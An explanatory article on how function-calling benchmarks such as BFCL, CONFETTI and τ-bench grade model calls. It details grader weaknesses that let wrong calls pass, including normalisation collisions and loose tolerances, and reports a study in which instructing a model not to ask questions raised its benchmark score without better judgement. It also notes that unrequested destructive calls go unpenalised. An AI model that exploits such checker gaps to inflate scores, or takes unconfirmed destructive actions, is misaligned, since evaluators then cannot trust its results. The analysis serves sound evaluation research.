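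The empty string in the last line means that the call may omit the unit. If the call includes one, it has to be Fahrenheit. For a user who asked for Celsius, the entry would be `"unit": ["celsius"]` without the empty string, and a call with no unit would fail. Deciding for each request whether an argument can safely be omitted avoids the false passes that come from ignoring every missing optional argument.

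The benchmark stores its accepted values separately from the questions. NVIDIA's *BFCL Evaluation Type*, a guide to running the benchmark, shows them in their own directory, with one file per test category. According to Gorilla, the official package has separate commands for generating outputs and grading them. A researcher who finds a mistake in the accepted values can therefore correct it and regrade the saved outputs without rerunning the model.

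### The checker's six steps

The checker first counts the calls. A simple task needs exactly one, and so does a "multiple" task, where the model chooses from several functions. It then goes through six steps and stops at the first failure:

1. The function name must equal the reference name, character for character.
2. Every parameter that the tool schema marks as required must be present.
3. Every argument in the call must appear in both the schema and the reference entry.
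4. The argument's type must match the schema, so an integer parameter needs an integer.
5. The argument's value must match something in its accepted-value set.
6. If the call leaves out a parameter that the entry contains, that parameter's set must include the empty string.

Steps 3 to 5 run on one argument at a time. The table shows the results for three outputs, using the entry above.

| Output | Result | Reason |
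|---|---|---|
| `get_weather(days=3, city="new york")` | pass | all six steps succeed |
| `get_weather(city="New York", days="3")` | fail at step 4 | `days` is text instead of an integer |
| `get_weather(city="New York, NY", days=3)` | fail at step 5 | this form of the name is not in the set |

The first output passes because the checker looks up arguments by name, ignores case in text, and finds the empty string among the accepted values for the unit. The second failure is reasonable, although some services would convert the text to a number. The third is a false failure if the weather service accepts "New York, NY", and adding that form to the accepted values would prevent it.

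Grading against this entry also gives the correct result for all six outputs from the first section, including the call without a unit and the call with "NYC", both of which plain structured comparison rejected.

Step 3 can reject a harmless argument. If the entry omitted `unit`, a call with `unit="fahrenheit"` would fail for having an unexpected parameter, even though the schema allows it and Fahrenheit is the default. Each entry therefore has to list every optional parameter that a model might reasonably fill in. Step 4 similarly rejects the nulls that models write in OpenAI's strict mode, because the port treats null as a value of the wrong type. The empty string in the set does not prevent this, because the checker consults it only when the argument is absent.

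The checker stops at the first failure, so if a call lacks a required parameter and also has two wrong values, the checker records only the missing parameter. A breakdown of errors by type will therefore understate how often models choose wrong values.

### Why the authors list answers instead of running the calls

If the benchmark ran each call and compared results, it would not need a list of accepted spellings, because two different calls that return the same result would both pass. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) describes three generations of checks for function calls: comparing syntax trees, running the call, and comparing the state that a series of calls leaves behind. The Berkeley benchmark used the first two from the start. Its dataset card (Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, 2024) lists 1,000 Python tasks for structured comparison and 240 for execution, plus 70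 executable tasks that send requests to web services.

Execution has its own drawbacks. Someone has to write a working version of each function, and NVIDIA's guide notes that the executable categories need API keys, the passwords for outside services. Stored results also soon go out of date, because a correct call for the current temperature in New York will return a different number next month.

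The port still contains the executable checks, and they are quite loose in places. For live numerical results, the code accepts anything within 20% of the stored value, although a comment beside it gives the limit as 5%. If the stored temperature for New York is 20 degrees, a call for the wrong city could pass whenever that city is between 16 and 24 degrees. When the stored value is negative, no call can pass, because the formula reverses the limits. For a stored value of −5, the result would have to be at least −4 and at most −6.

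For web requests, the port checks the form of the response but not its values. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard's card gives the example of a service that lists public holidays for a given year and country. The port would compare the number of holidays and the names of the fields in each record. A call for the wrong year would often pass, because it would return the same number of holidays with the same fields.

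Structured comparison avoids these problems because the grader needs only the model's output, the schema and the list of accepted values. The same output always gets the same verdict. Patil and colleagues cite speed and reliability as reasons for the method.

Structured comparison works only when someone can list the right answers. According to the dataset card, the authors did not use it for web requests because a complicated service allows too many correct calls. They also wrote 100 tasks with SQL, a language for querying databases, but left them out of the leaderboard because different SQL calls can do the same thing. For instance, a condition could be `age > 30` or `30 < age`. The relevance category accepts any call because, according to the card, its tasks could have "infinitely many correct function calls".

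These exclusions limit the single-turn score to tasks whose answers the authors could write down in advance. Those tasks probably include fewer open-ended requests than real use does, so a model that handles vague requests well would get little credit for it.

The abstract of Patil and colleagues' ICML paper doesn't report how often structured comparison and execution give different verdicts on the same call. This can't be worked out from the scores on the two parts of the benchmark, because the parts contain different tasks. Two models could rank in the same order on both parts even if the graders would give different verdicts on many individual calls. Another structured checker, by Agarwal and colleagues, gave different verdicts from the Berkeley checker on 73 of 2,351 single-turn outputs.

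### What string normalisation merges

Before comparing text, the checker normalises both the model's value and the accepted values. It deletes spaces and the characters `,` `.` `/` `-` `_` `*` and `^`, changes capital letters to lower case, and turns single quotation marks into double ones. A comment in the code explains the purpose using the example of a date, which a model could write with or without a comma and a space.

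The table shows some derived examples. In each row, the checker treats the two strings as equal.

| Accepted value | Model's value | Both become | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `April 1, 2024` | `April 1 2024` | `april12024` | yes |
| `x**2` | `x^2` | `x2` | yes, both can mean x squared |
| `x^2` | `x*2` | `x2` | no |
| `1/12/2024` | `11/2/2024` | `1122024` | no |
| `1.5` | `15` | `15` | no |
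| `40.7, -74.0` | `40.7, 74.0` | `407740` | no |
| `report_1.txt` | `report1.txt` | `report1txt` | no |

Normalisation prevents the false failures in the first two rows but creates the false passes in the other five. If a function takes a formula as text, x squared, x times two, x minus two and x divided by two would all become `x2`. Only x plus two would stay different, because the checker keeps plus signs. The coordinates in the sixth row lose their minus sign, which moves the location from New York to Central Asia.

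A collision changes a score only when the model gives a wrong value that the checker cannot distinguish from an accepted one, which is unlikely for the dates in the table. A more common mistake is to swap the day and the month. The checker usually detects this, since `1/12/2024` and `12/1/2024` remain different, but it misses the swap between `1/11/2024` and `11/1/2024`. Dates with leading zeros, such as `2024-01-12`, are safer because each part has a fixed length.

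Dropped minus signs, misplaced decimal points and slightly wrong file names seem more likely in practice. Numbers can be wrongly accepted in this way only when the schema declares them as text. For example, if the schema declares a dose as text and the accepted value is "2.5 mg", a tenfold overdose of "25 mg" would pass.

Ignoring capitalization can also mean accepting a call that would fail. The schema for `get_weather` allows only the lowercase units `celsius` and `fahrenheit`. The port doesn't check values against this list, so it accepts `unit="Fahrenheit"`, which a service that enforces its schema would reject. Capitalization can also matter in file names, since many systems treat `README` and `readme` as different files.

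The empty string, which marks a parameter that may be omitted, causes another false pass because the checker normalises it along with the real values. A call with `unit=""` therefore matches the marker, and so does `unit="-"`, because the checker deletes the hyphen. A service might well treat an empty unit as an error, even though it would have supplied a default if the argument had been absent.

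Normalisation does not remove every harmless difference. The checker keeps accents, so "São Paulo" and "Sao Paulo" do not match. It also keeps colons and the letter T that some timestamps put between the date and the time, so `2024-04-01T10:00:00` does not match `2024-04-01 10:00:00`. "O’Hare" with a curly apostrophe does not match the same name with a straight one.

A single rule for all strings will always be too loose for some arguments and too strict for others. A grader could do better with separate rules for dates, file names and formulas, since the schema's descriptions often explain what a string should contain. The authors would then have to label the parameters or write code that identifies each kind of string.

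### Types and numbers

The checker is stricter about types. It rejects the text `"3"` and the truth value `True` for an integer parameter. It also rejects `3.0`, although JSON has only one type for numbers. Rejecting `3.0` is defensible for Python functions because some operations, such as counting through a range of days, do not accept it.

The checker accepts integers as floats, which are numbers with a decimal part, so a call with `distance=5` matches an accepted value of `5.0`. This does little harm in Python, where arithmetic mixes the two types freely, though a strictly typed service might reject the integer. The rule does not extend to numbers inside lists. If the only accepted value for a required list of floats is `[1.0, 2.5]`, the port rejects `[1, 2.5]` at the type check, even though the values are equal.

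A Python tuple is like a list that a program cannot change. The reference files use JSON, which has no tuples, so when the schema specifies a tuple, the checker converts the model's tuple to a list. It therefore cannot detect when a model wrongly supplies a list, a limitation noted in a code comment. This matters only if the real function treats the two types differently, and many do not.

Some requests require the model to pass a variable, such as `user_age`, instead of a number. The accepted values then include the variable's name as a string, which the checker compares exactly, including capitalization. But the decoder strips quotation marks from strings, so `age=user_age` and `age="user_age"` decode to the same value. The checker accepts both, although the second call would give the function a string where it needs a number.

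Numbers must equal an accepted value exactly. This is the right rule for numbers that the user states, such as 150 shares or an account number, because any tolerance would let through wrong digits. It works less well when the model has to convert or calculate a value. A person who is 5 feet 10 inches tall is 1.778 metres tall, but a call with `height=1.78` would fail unless the accepted values included 1.78. A physics function might take the strength of gravity as an argument, and 9.8 would fail if 9.81 were the only accepted value. Even `0.1+0.2` fails against 0.3, because the decoder calculates the sum and Python returns 0.30000000000000004.

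Whoever writes the reference answers can add rounded values to the accepted ones, but has to foresee them. Each calculated argument could instead have its own tolerance, though the reference format has no field for one.

For Java and JavaScript tasks, the decoder leaves each argument as text, and a separate converter turns it into a value of the right type. The change that added the port to Llama Stack does not include these converters but imports them from another package, `evals`. If that package is missing, the port records a syntax error for any call that reaches this step, so every otherwise correct Java or JavaScript call with arguments would fail. This would affect up to 150 of the 550 curated simple tasks.

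### Unlisted synonyms and reordered lists

An accepted-value set contains only the values that someone thought to include. If it listed "New York" and "New York City" but not "NYC", the checker would reject a call using "NYC" that a reasonable person would accept. The checker has no synonym list and does not evaluate meaning. The advantage is that no value passes merely because it resembles the right answer, as "LA" might for Louisiana.

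The lists have needed corrections since publication. Gorilla's release notes include a fix to the accepted answers in the "parallel" and "parallel multiple" categories, and later notes include another fix to the version 2 data and answers. The same model output can therefore pass under one version of the benchmark and fail under another, so published scores should include the benchmark version. Kovalenko and Redchych, writing in November 2026, specify the package from 23 March of that year.

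List arguments are harder to cover because the checker compares each list as a whole. Suppose a music service has a function that searches by tags, and the accepted value is `["jazz", "piano"]`. A call with `["piano", "jazz"]` fails, even if the service ignores the order of the tags. The accepted values could include both orders, but three tags would need 6 entries, four would need 24 and five would need 120.

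Alternative spellings multiply the number of lists needed, because they cannot be listed separately for each item. Three cities with two acceptable names each give 8 combinations of names and 6 orders, so a complete set would need 48 lists. Normalisation covers spellings that differ only in case or in the punctuation it deletes, but not pairs such as "New York" and "NYC".

The strict rule suits lists such as delivery routes, but it produces false failures wherever the order is irrelevant.

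A dictionary argument holds named fields, such as the numbers of adults and children in a hotel booking. The reference can give each field its own set of accepted values, and the model can omit a field if its set includes an empty string. The fields can appear in any order, but if the argument is a list of dictionaries, the dictionaries must appear in the same order as in the reference.

### Combinations of accepted values

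The checker looks at each argument separately, which creates a problem when two arguments depend on each other. Suppose a user asks a fitness app to record a 5 km run. Both of these calls are correct:

```
log_run(distance=5, unit="km")
log_run(distance=5000, unit="m")
```

A call can correctly give the length of a run as 5 "km" or 5000 "m", but the format can't list these as two complete alternatives because it holds only one collection of sets for each expected call. To accept both, the entry would have to list 5 and 5000 as distances and "km" and "m" as units, so it would also accept 5 metres and 5,000 kilometres. If the entry listed only 5 and "km", the checker would reject the call that uses metres.

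Times cause the same difficulty. For a two-hour meeting tomorrow afternoon, the accepted values might be 1, 2 or 3 p.m. for the start and 3, 4 or 5 p.m. for the end. A call that books the meeting from 3 to 3 or from 1 to 5 would then pass. Listing more values is fairer to models that choose a different reasonable time, but it also lets through more bad combinations.

The function name has no set of accepted values. In a "multiple" task, the model might have one function for daily forecasts and another for weekly ones. Either could be a reasonable choice for a question about the next seven days, but the checker accepts only the one that the benchmark's authors chose. They can avoid this problem by offering functions with clearly different purposes, which makes the grading fairer but the choice easier than it may be in a real application.

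### Matching parallel calls

When a request needs several calls, the checker requires the right number of them but ignores their order. It compares the first reference call with the model's calls one by one until it finds a match, sets that pair aside, and repeats this for each remaining reference call. A single unmatched or extra call fails the whole task.

Parallel calls are easier to match than lists because their order doesn't matter. If a model gets the weather in three cities through three separate calls, the cities can be in any order, but if it passes them as a list in one call, the list must follow an order included in the accepted values.

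The matching method has a flaw because it always takes the first match and never reconsiders it. Suppose a user wants one fare to either of two London airports, Heathrow (LHR) or Gatwick (LGW), and another fare to Heathrow. The references could be:

```
{"get_fare": {"to": ["LHR", "LGW"]}}
{"get_fare": {"to": ["LHR"]}}
```

The first reference accepts either Heathrow or Gatwick, and the second accepts only Heathrow. The model writes `get_fare(to="LHR")` and then `get_fare(to="LGW")`. The checker pairs the first reference with the first call it accepts, which is the Heathrow call. Only the Gatwick call is left for the second reference, so the task fails, even though swapping the pairs would satisfy both references. If the model writes the same two calls in the opposite order, the task passes.

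This is a greedy method. It can cause false failures but adds no false passes, because whenever it succeeds it has found a valid pairing. Trying every pairing would prevent these failures and take little computation, since four calls have only 24 possible pairings. Putting the stricter reference first would also fix this example.

The flaw probably affects few of the 440 single-turn tasks in Version 4's two parallel categories. It arises only when a task has two reference calls to the same function whose accepted values overlap for every argument without being identical, so a request for the weather in three different cities cannot trigger it. The flaw is more likely when arguments have more accepted values, because larger sets are more likely to overlap.

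Ignoring order can also cause false passes when one call depends on another. If a user wants to cancel one share order and spend the released money on a second, the checker would pass the two calls even if the purchase came first. The port includes a function that enforces order, but the main routine never uses it. That function also stores the reference calls by function name, so it could not represent a task that needs the same function twice.

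## One checker on five datasets: Microsoft's Switchcraft comparison

The Berkeley checker works best with references written for it, which can list several accepted values for each argument. Agarwal and colleagues, a team mostly from Microsoft, tried it on four datasets from other sources, and it rejected about two thirds of the calls.

Microsoft researchers were building Switchcraft, a program that sends each request to the cheapest language model likely to answer it correctly. To train it, they had to know which models had answered which requests correctly. Running the function calls was impractical because the requests involved thousands of tools, many private. They therefore compared each call with a reference, first using BFCL's checker and then using one they wrote.

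The table shows the results for one model, GPT-5.3-chat. Both checkers graded the same outputs, so the model's behaviour cannot explain the differences.

| Dataset | Outputs | Only the new checker accepts | Only BFCL's checker accepts | Score, BFCL's checker | Score, new checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, single-turn | 2,351 | 67 | 6 | 84.13% | 86.73% |
| Hermes | 8,940 | 2,531 | 139 | 59.73% | 86.49% |
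| Glaive | 83,814 | 37,277 | 2 | 43.99% | 88.46% |
| xLAM-60K | 60,000 | 39,302 | 323 | 17.35% | 82.32% |
| CONFETTI | 506 | 269 | 0 | 0.00% | 53.16% |
| All | 155,611 | 79,446 | 470 | 35.08% | 85.84% |

The scores differ by less than three points on BFCL's data, but on xLAM-60K, a set of single-turn requests from Salesforce, the same model gets either 17% or 82% depending on how its calls are graded. Agarwal and colleagues published these figures in May 2026 and kept them in a later revision.

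The overall gap of 51 points mostly reflects Glaive and xLAM-60K, which supply 92% of the outputs. If all five datasets counted equally, the averages would be 41% and 79%. Glaive's 83,814 records contain only 28,817 distinct conversation texts, so one mismatch can count several times. Part of Hermes also comes from Glaive, so the two datasets are not fully independent.

### Five causes of rejection

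Agarwal and colleagues studied the calls that BFCL's checker rejected and found five recurring causes. The simplest is the order of items in a list:

```
reference:  search_books(keywords=["mystery", "haunted house"], genre="mystery")
model:      search_books(keywords=["haunted house", "mystery"], genre="mystery")
```

BFCL's checker compares lists in order, so this call fails. The new checker compares simple lists as multisets, ignoring order but still counting repeated items. This is right for keywords, but the rule covers every simple list, so the checker would also accept the coordinates `[-74.0, 40.7]` in place of `[40.7, -74.0]`, which moves the location from New York to Antarctica.

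The main text describes comparing lists of objects, such as courses with their grades, as sets, but the appendix describes comparing them as multisets. Under set comparison, which ignores repetition, an order for two identical tickets would match an order for one.

Another cause is default values. In one example, the model calls `top_players_by_matchmaking(limit=50)`, while the reference also contains `page=0`. The schema's description of `page` includes the words "Default is 0", so both calls do the same thing. The new checker reads this default from the description and accepts the omission. The paper describes this rule only for arguments that the model leaves out, although a model that writes `page=0` when the reference omits it is equally correct.

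BFCL's checker also rejects strings over small differences in format, such as "15 June" when the reference is "15th June", or a timestamp that lacks the reference's final Z. The new checker converts case, spaces, punctuation and timestamps to a common form. If two strings still differ and the reference contains a space, the checker accepts a close match.

The paper makes BFCL's text rule look stricter than it is. It lists "Office conference room" and "office conference room" as a mismatch, but it also describes BFCL's comparison as case-insensitive, so that call must have failed because of its date. It also says that BFCL does not normalise spaces or punctuation, but Llama Stack's port deletes spaces and seven punctuation marks.

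Agarwal and colleagues' timestamp rule is also risky because it treats `1990-05-15T00:00:00` and `1990-05-15T00:00:00Z` as the same moment. The Z means Coordinated Universal Time, but a timestamp without a marker often means local time. Confusing the two is harmless for a birthdate but could shift an appointment in New York by four or five hours.

Nested objects fail because BFCL's checker looks up the schema's type name in a fixed table that lacks some standard names. The table has `dict` and `float`, which BFCL's own schemas use, but not `object` and `number`, which the JSON Schema standard uses. In the paper's example, a call to `sync_salesforce_data` passes the login details for two services inside one object. The object is identical to the reference, but the lookup fails and the checker abandons the entry. Llama Stack's port then logs a syntax error, even though the model's output parsed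 successfully. The new checker adds the missing names and compares nested objects field by field.

The last cause is an ambiguity in the reference format. A user wants the elements that three lists have in common, and the model passes all three:

```
find_common_elements(arrays=[[1,2,3,4,5], [2,3,4,6,7], [2,3,8,9,10]])
```

This argument is also identical to the reference. But BFCL stores the accepted values for each argument in a list, so its checker treats the three rows as three alternative answers. It rejects the full argument, and in the port it would accept a call with only one row, even though one row is useless for finding common elements. The new checker treats the rows as one value if the schema declares a list of lists.

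### How much of the gap comes from conversion

These examples do not all show that BFCL's rules are too strict. In Llama Stack's port, three of the failures would disappear if the references followed BFCL's own conventions:

- For the omitted page number, the accepted values would be `[0, ""]`, which allows the model to leave the argument out.
- For the login details, the schema would use `dict` instead of `object`, and each field would have its own list of accepted values.
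- For the three lists, the reference would have one more pair of brackets, so that the whole argument counted as a single accepted value.

Agarwal and colleagues converted every dataset to a format resembling BFCL's and cleaned some of the references. A converter could have changed the type names and added the brackets automatically, but it cannot easily supply the judgements that BFCL's developers made for each request, such as which arguments a model may omit.

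The port's comments show that its developers knew some of these limits. In one, they wrote that the function for comparing dictionaries does not handle nested ones, but that this is enough because the current dataset contains only simple ones. The checker was adequate for that dataset but caused problems when someone used it on others.

The zero on CONFETTI, Amazon's conversation benchmark, also looks like a format problem. *CONFETTI* extended BFCL's checker with softer scoring for text, and the 11 models it tested scored between 18% and 41%. GPT-5.3-chat, a much newer model, is unlikely to have gotten all 506 calls wrong. In the port, a correct call fails if any of its arguments has the type `number`, or if the function's schema omits the list of required parameters, as JSON Schema permits. Mismatches like these could make every call in a dataset fail before the checker compares any values.

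The paper does not divide the 79,446 disagreements among the five causes, so the share due to conversion is unknown. The result on BFCL's own data better shows how strict BFCL's rules are, because those references have the right format. On that data, the new checker accepts 67 calls that BFCL's checker rejects, or 2.8% of the total. The comparison therefore gives no reason to think that the leaderboard's single-turn scores are 50 points too low. It does show that a researcher who uses BFCL's checker on another dataset can get a meaningless score without noticing.

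### What the new checker may wrongly accept

Agarwal and colleagues label the 79,446 disagreements "false negatives", but no one confirmed that each call was correct. If the new checker is too lenient, that count also includes incorrect calls that it passed.

The similarity test for text is the most likely source of false passes. It uses DistilBERT, a small language model, to turn each string into a vector (a list of numbers), then calculates the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Identical strings score 1, and the checker accepts any score of 0.85 or higher.

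This test can recognise a reworded message, but it can also give a high score to strings that differ in one important word. "Savings account" and "checking account" occur in similar contexts, and "15 June 2026" and "16 June 2026" differ by one digit. Both references contain spaces, so both pairs would go to the similarity test if they still differed after normalisation. Someone would have to run the model to see whether either pair exceeds 0.85, but no cutoff can guarantee that a tool will treat two strings the same way.

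The paper's experiments give some reason to doubt cosine similarity. Agarwal and colleagues also tried using it to choose a model, by comparing a new request with earlier ones, but dropped it because it "could not separate confusable cases".

The similarity test also misses one of the paper's examples of harmless variation. Agarwal and colleagues argue that a grader must accept "IL" for "Illinois". But the test doesn't run on "Illinois" because it contains no space, and normalising case and punctuation does not expand an abbreviation. Like BFCL's checker, the new one would accept "IL" only if the reference included it.

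When Agarwal and colleagues prepared the training labels, they counted an answer as correct if its match score was at least 0.75, a threshold they attribute to BFCL version 3. Llama Stack's port of that version has no such threshold for single-turn calls and returns only valid or invalid. If the score is the share of parts that match, an answer with one wrong part in four would pass. That would conflict with the paper's claim that a single wrong argument can have serious consequences.

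Agarwal and colleagues validated their checker with unit tests, a manual review of random entries and an LLM judge, GPT-4o. They report no sample size or agreement rate for the manual review. The LLM judge is weak evidence against false passes. The team had already rejected a strong model as the main grader because it often accepted subtly wrong values, and a judge with that weakness would tend to miss the same errors as the similarity test.

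Their method of finding problems also favoured leniency, because they examined calls that BFCL's checker had rejected. Those calls can reveal rules that are too strict but not rules that are too loose. Reviewing a random sample of the 79,446 calls would test the result directly. If all 300 calls in such a sample were correct, the share of wrong calls overall would probably be below 1%.

Even without that review, it is fairly safe to conclude that BFCL's checker transferred badly to this converted data. If half of the 79,446 calls were actually wrong, the model's overall score would fall from 86% to 60%, still 25 points above the score from BFCL's checker. The 85.84% figure is less certain as a measure of how often GPT-5.3-chat was right.

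The comparison covers only one model. Another model might write out more defaults or keep lists in the user's order, and its gap would then be different. The later section on rankings considers whether such differences change which model comes first.

### Correcting the references in CONFETTI

A good checker still gives wrong results when the reference call is wrong. While reading early results, Agarwal and colleagues noticed that some of CONFETTI's reference calls did not fit the conversation, so they reviewed the whole dataset.

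GPT-5 checked each entry's reference call against the conversation and the available functions. If it marked the call as wrong, it proposed a correction with an explanation. A human reviewer then accepted the correction, rejected it or set the entry aside to edit by hand. The hand-edited entries went through a second round of checks.

In the revised paper, this process changed 71 reference calls, or 14.0% of the dataset. It also changed the user's words in 86 entries. Because 19 entries needed both, the total is 138 of 506, or 27%. The May version reported 69 corrected references and 137 changed entries, and it sorted the 69 corrections by type:

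| Error in the reference | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong argument value | 21 | The user asks about a savings account, but the reference has the checking account's number |
| Invalid format | 16 | The function expects a plain date, but the reference has a timestamp with hour 24 |
| Wrong function | 14 | The user asks what an insurance policy covers, but the reference fetches general policy information |
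| Wrong free text | 7 | The user says "white elephant RSVP", but the reference has "Secret Santa RSVP" |
| Faulty reasoning about the conversation | 6 | The reference searches for flights to an airport before working out its distance |
| Wrong date or time | 5 | The user wants 4:20 p.m. Eastern time, but the reference books 09:20 UTC instead of 20:20 |

These errors remained despite a fairly careful process. Professional linguists wrote CONFETTI's conversations, filled in the calls through forms that checked values against the schema, and edited the data after an internal review. But a schema check can't catch a mix-up between savings and checking accounts, and it may miss an hour of 24 if the schema declares the date as text.

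Nearly all the changes to users' words concerned missing years. A user might ask to fly on 25 December, while the reference contains `2023-12-25`. CONFETTI's writers probably knew the year because they received a reference time for each conversation. The conversation did not mention the year, so a model that chose a different one or asked the user for it would fail. Agarwal and colleagues added the year to the request and left the reference unchanged.

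*CONFETTI* itself contains an early sign of such problems. It used GPT-4o-mini to check whether the conversation explicitly mentioned each argument value, and only 83.1% of the reference values passed. The test was harsh, since it counted an airport code as invented if nobody in the conversation had said it, but it would also have caught many of the missing years.

The review probably missed some errors, because the human reviewer saw only the entries that GPT-5 had flagged. GPT-5's suggestions may also have shifted the reference answers towards those that OpenAI's models tend to give, and six of the eight models in the Switchcraft experiments come from OpenAI. CONFETTI used human writers partly to avoid favouring any family of models. Agarwal and colleagues plan to publish their corrections so that others can reject individual changes.

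### Wrong references look like strict matching

A task fails if the model correctly passes the savings account's number but the reference has the checking account's. It also fails if the model lists the right keywords in a different order from a correct reference and the checker requires the same order. In both cases, the results contain a correct call that differs from the reference, and the model loses the same credit.

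A looser rule for lists would fix the keyword problem, but someone has to correct the reference for the account number, because no reasonable rule would accept one account number in place of another. A wrong reference can also produce a false pass, because a model that confuses the two accounts matches it exactly. Strict matching against a correct reference does not produce false passes of this kind.

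Loosening the checker can even hide a bad reference. If the reference is mistakenly "Secret Santa RSVP" and the model correctly writes "white elephant RSVP", a loose similarity test may pass the model, but only because it does not detect a real difference. With a correct reference, the same test would pass a model that wrote "Secret Santa" by mistake.

Grading the same outputs with each checker, against both the original and the corrected references, would separate the effect of the checkers' rules from the effect of the data. The data alone might have caused a perfect model to fail up to 27% of the original CONFETTI entries, so part of the low performance that CONFETTI attributed to the models may have come from the benchmark.

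The same doubt applies to tasks that no model solves. In the revised experiments, which replaced Glaive with another dataset for training and testing, all eight models failed the same 14.3% of test queries, which Agarwal and colleagues call "impossible". They later added two newer models, GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna, which together solved only about 4% of these queries. This is weak evidence, because both models scored lower overall than GPT-5.3-chat. Still, ten models with different strengths should have solved more of the queries if they were merely difficult. Some queries probably have a wrong reference or a correct answer that the checker does not recognise.

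## Comparing the final state: BFCL multi-turn and τ²-bench

A list of accepted calls becomes hard to write when a task takes many steps. An agent that processes a refund might look up the customer by email or by order number, check the order once or twice, and refund two items together or separately. All of these routes can give the customer the correct refund. Each optional lookup doubles the number of correct sequences, so ten of them allow 1,024.

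State comparison avoids this by running the calls in a simulated system and checking what they changed. The multi-turn part of the Berkeley leaderboard checks after every user message. τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench, which test customer-service agents, check once at the end of the conversation.

### One refund, two routes

Suppose a customer returns a lamp that cost $40 and a rug that cost $60. The benchmark's reference has one call, and the agent makes four:

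```
Reference:
refund_items(order=1001, items=["lamp", "rug"])

Agent:
find_customer(email="ana@example.com")
get_order(order=1001)
refund_items(order=1001, items=["rug"])
refund_items(order=1001, items=["lamp"])
```

The Berkeley leaderboard's single-turn checker would fail the agent for making the wrong number of calls. State comparison instead runs the reference call on one copy of the shop's database and the agent's calls on an identical copy, then compares the resulting databases.

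| Field | At the start | After the reference call | After the agent's calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | delivered | refunded | refunded |
| Rug | delivered | refunded | refunded |
| Returned to card | $0 | $100 | $100 |

The two lookups changed nothing and the two refunds add up to the right amount, so the agent passes. Running the calls also catches ordering mistakes, which the single-turn checker ignores. For example, a simulated trading account can reject a purchase that comes before the money is available.

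Now suppose `refund_items` also takes an optional note, which the database stores with the order. The reference call has the note "Returned by customer", and the agent writes "Customer sent back lamp and rug". The customer didn't ask for a note and gets the same $100 either way, but the databases differ, so a full comparison fails the agent. The same would happen if the database kept a list of refunds, because the agent made two.

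Leaving the note out of the comparison would fix this task but could break another, where the customer asks the agent to record that the rug arrived damaged. Checking only the lamp, the rug and the amount would wrongly pass an agent that also cancelled one of the customer's other orders.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) recommends including in the reference every final state that a successful agent could reach, and checking the parts of the system that should stay the same. Both are sensible, but someone has to decide which differences matter for each task, just as someone has to for each argument when writing accepted-value sets. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, missed alternatives account for 14.0% of the failures audited in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026).

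### How BFCL grades each turn

The Berkeley leaderboard has 800 multi-turn conversations, which use eight simulated services such as a file system, a trading account and a travel agency. Kovalenko and Redchych read the checker's code in the package from March 2026. For each turn, it works as follows:

1. It runs the model's calls in order on Python objects that simulate the services. It silently drops any step that it cannot decode.
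2. It runs the reference calls on a second set of objects.
3. It compares the values stored in the two sets, skipping those whose names start with an underscore, which Python programmers use for internal details.
4. It checks that every result the reference calls returned in this turn is also among the results the model has received so far, in any order.

The turn also fails if the reference contains a call and the model makes none. According to EvalScope's *BFCL-v3*, a model that takes more than 20 steps in a turn fails as well.

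A conversation passes only if every turn passes, so a model with a 90% chance of passing each turn, independently of the others, would pass about 66% of four-turn conversations. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a model gets no credit for fixing an earlier mistake in a later turn.

Step 4 exists because lookups don't change the state. It catches a request for an eight-day forecast instead of a three-day one, because the result differs from the reference result.

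However, step 4 covers all the reference calls, including those that change the state, so it brings back some of the strictness of matching calls. In the refund example, the reference call might return "Refunded $100", while the agent would receive "Refunded $60" and "Refunded $40". The agent would fail even though the databases are identical. A model that copies a file and deletes the original could fail for the same reason if the reference moves the file with a single call.

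Checking after every turn creates another kind of false failure. Liu and Han (2026), in *Asking Earns Nothing*, note that a model can fail a conversation by finishing work one turn earlier than the script expects. At the end of that turn, its state includes changes that the reference state doesn't have yet, so the two don't match. When the user asks for the work in the next turn, the model may have no call left to make, which also counts as a failure.

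### What extra calls cost

The checker doesn't penalize extra calls as long as the final state is right and the required results are present. An agent can therefore look at an order twice, but it can also delete a file and recreate it. In a real system, that could lose the file's history or interrupt someone using it.

Kovalenko and Redchych replayed saved conversations from 11 open models and counted the calls that the reference did not contain. The leading model's score fell by 14.5 points when they also required it to make no unrequested destructive calls, meaning calls that delete data, move money, reach other people or act on the physical world. The models stayed in nearly the same order under this stricter score (rank correlation 0.98).

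The rule probably counts some harmless calls. It treats a function as destructive if any one of four annotators considered it so, and a call as unrequested if it is missing from the reference, even when the model is solving the task in another reasonable way. Still, the official score cannot distinguish a careful model from one that makes unwanted changes and then undoes them.

Skipping values in step 3 lets a smaller error through. The file system stores its current folder under a name with an underscore, so a model that moves to the wrong folder passes unless a later call reveals the mistake. Of the 128 functions, only `cd` has all its effects hidden this way.

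### Questions that nobody answers

BFCL's user messages follow a fixed script, so the model's questions go unanswered. A model that asks for confirmation before cancelling an order makes no call in that turn and fails.

In 322 of the 734 turns in BFCL's basic category, the reference deletes, sends, pays or does something else destructive without the user confirming it first. Many companies want their agents to ask before an irreversible step, and a model trained to do so would score worse on BFCL, though one can argue that a user who has clearly asked for a cancellation doesn't need a second question. When Kovalenko and Redchych added a scripted user that answers confirmation questions, the models that asked recovered up to four points.

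Two of the four categories are supposed to reward the model for asking questions. They leave a function or a piece of information out of one turn and supply it in the next. For example, the user might ask the model to buy shares without naming the company. The reference for that turn is empty because the model should ask which company the user means.

Liu and Han found that the checker skips any turn with an empty reference, so it doesn't check whether the model asked for the company's name or guessed it. A wrong purchase may still cause a failure later because it stays in the simulated account, but the model gets no credit for asking a good question. BFCL's developers once checked these turns, but they removed the check after eight days and said they would instead assess whether the model acts correctly once it has the information.

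To see what the official score rewards, Liu and Han added one line to GPT-5.4's input telling it to act directly and not ask questions. In the category with missing information, the model then attempted a state-changing call on the incomplete turn 22.8% of the time, up from 11.4%, and its official score rose from 31.5% to 45.0%.

They also measured whether the model could tell when to act. They paired 223 incomplete requests with complete versions, and averaged how often the model acted on the complete ones and held back on the incomplete ones. The added line changed this average by only 1.1 points, which is within the margin of error. The model had become more willing to act in general, and the official score rose because the model asked fewer questions on the turns that the checker grades.

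### How τ-bench and τ²-bench combine their checks

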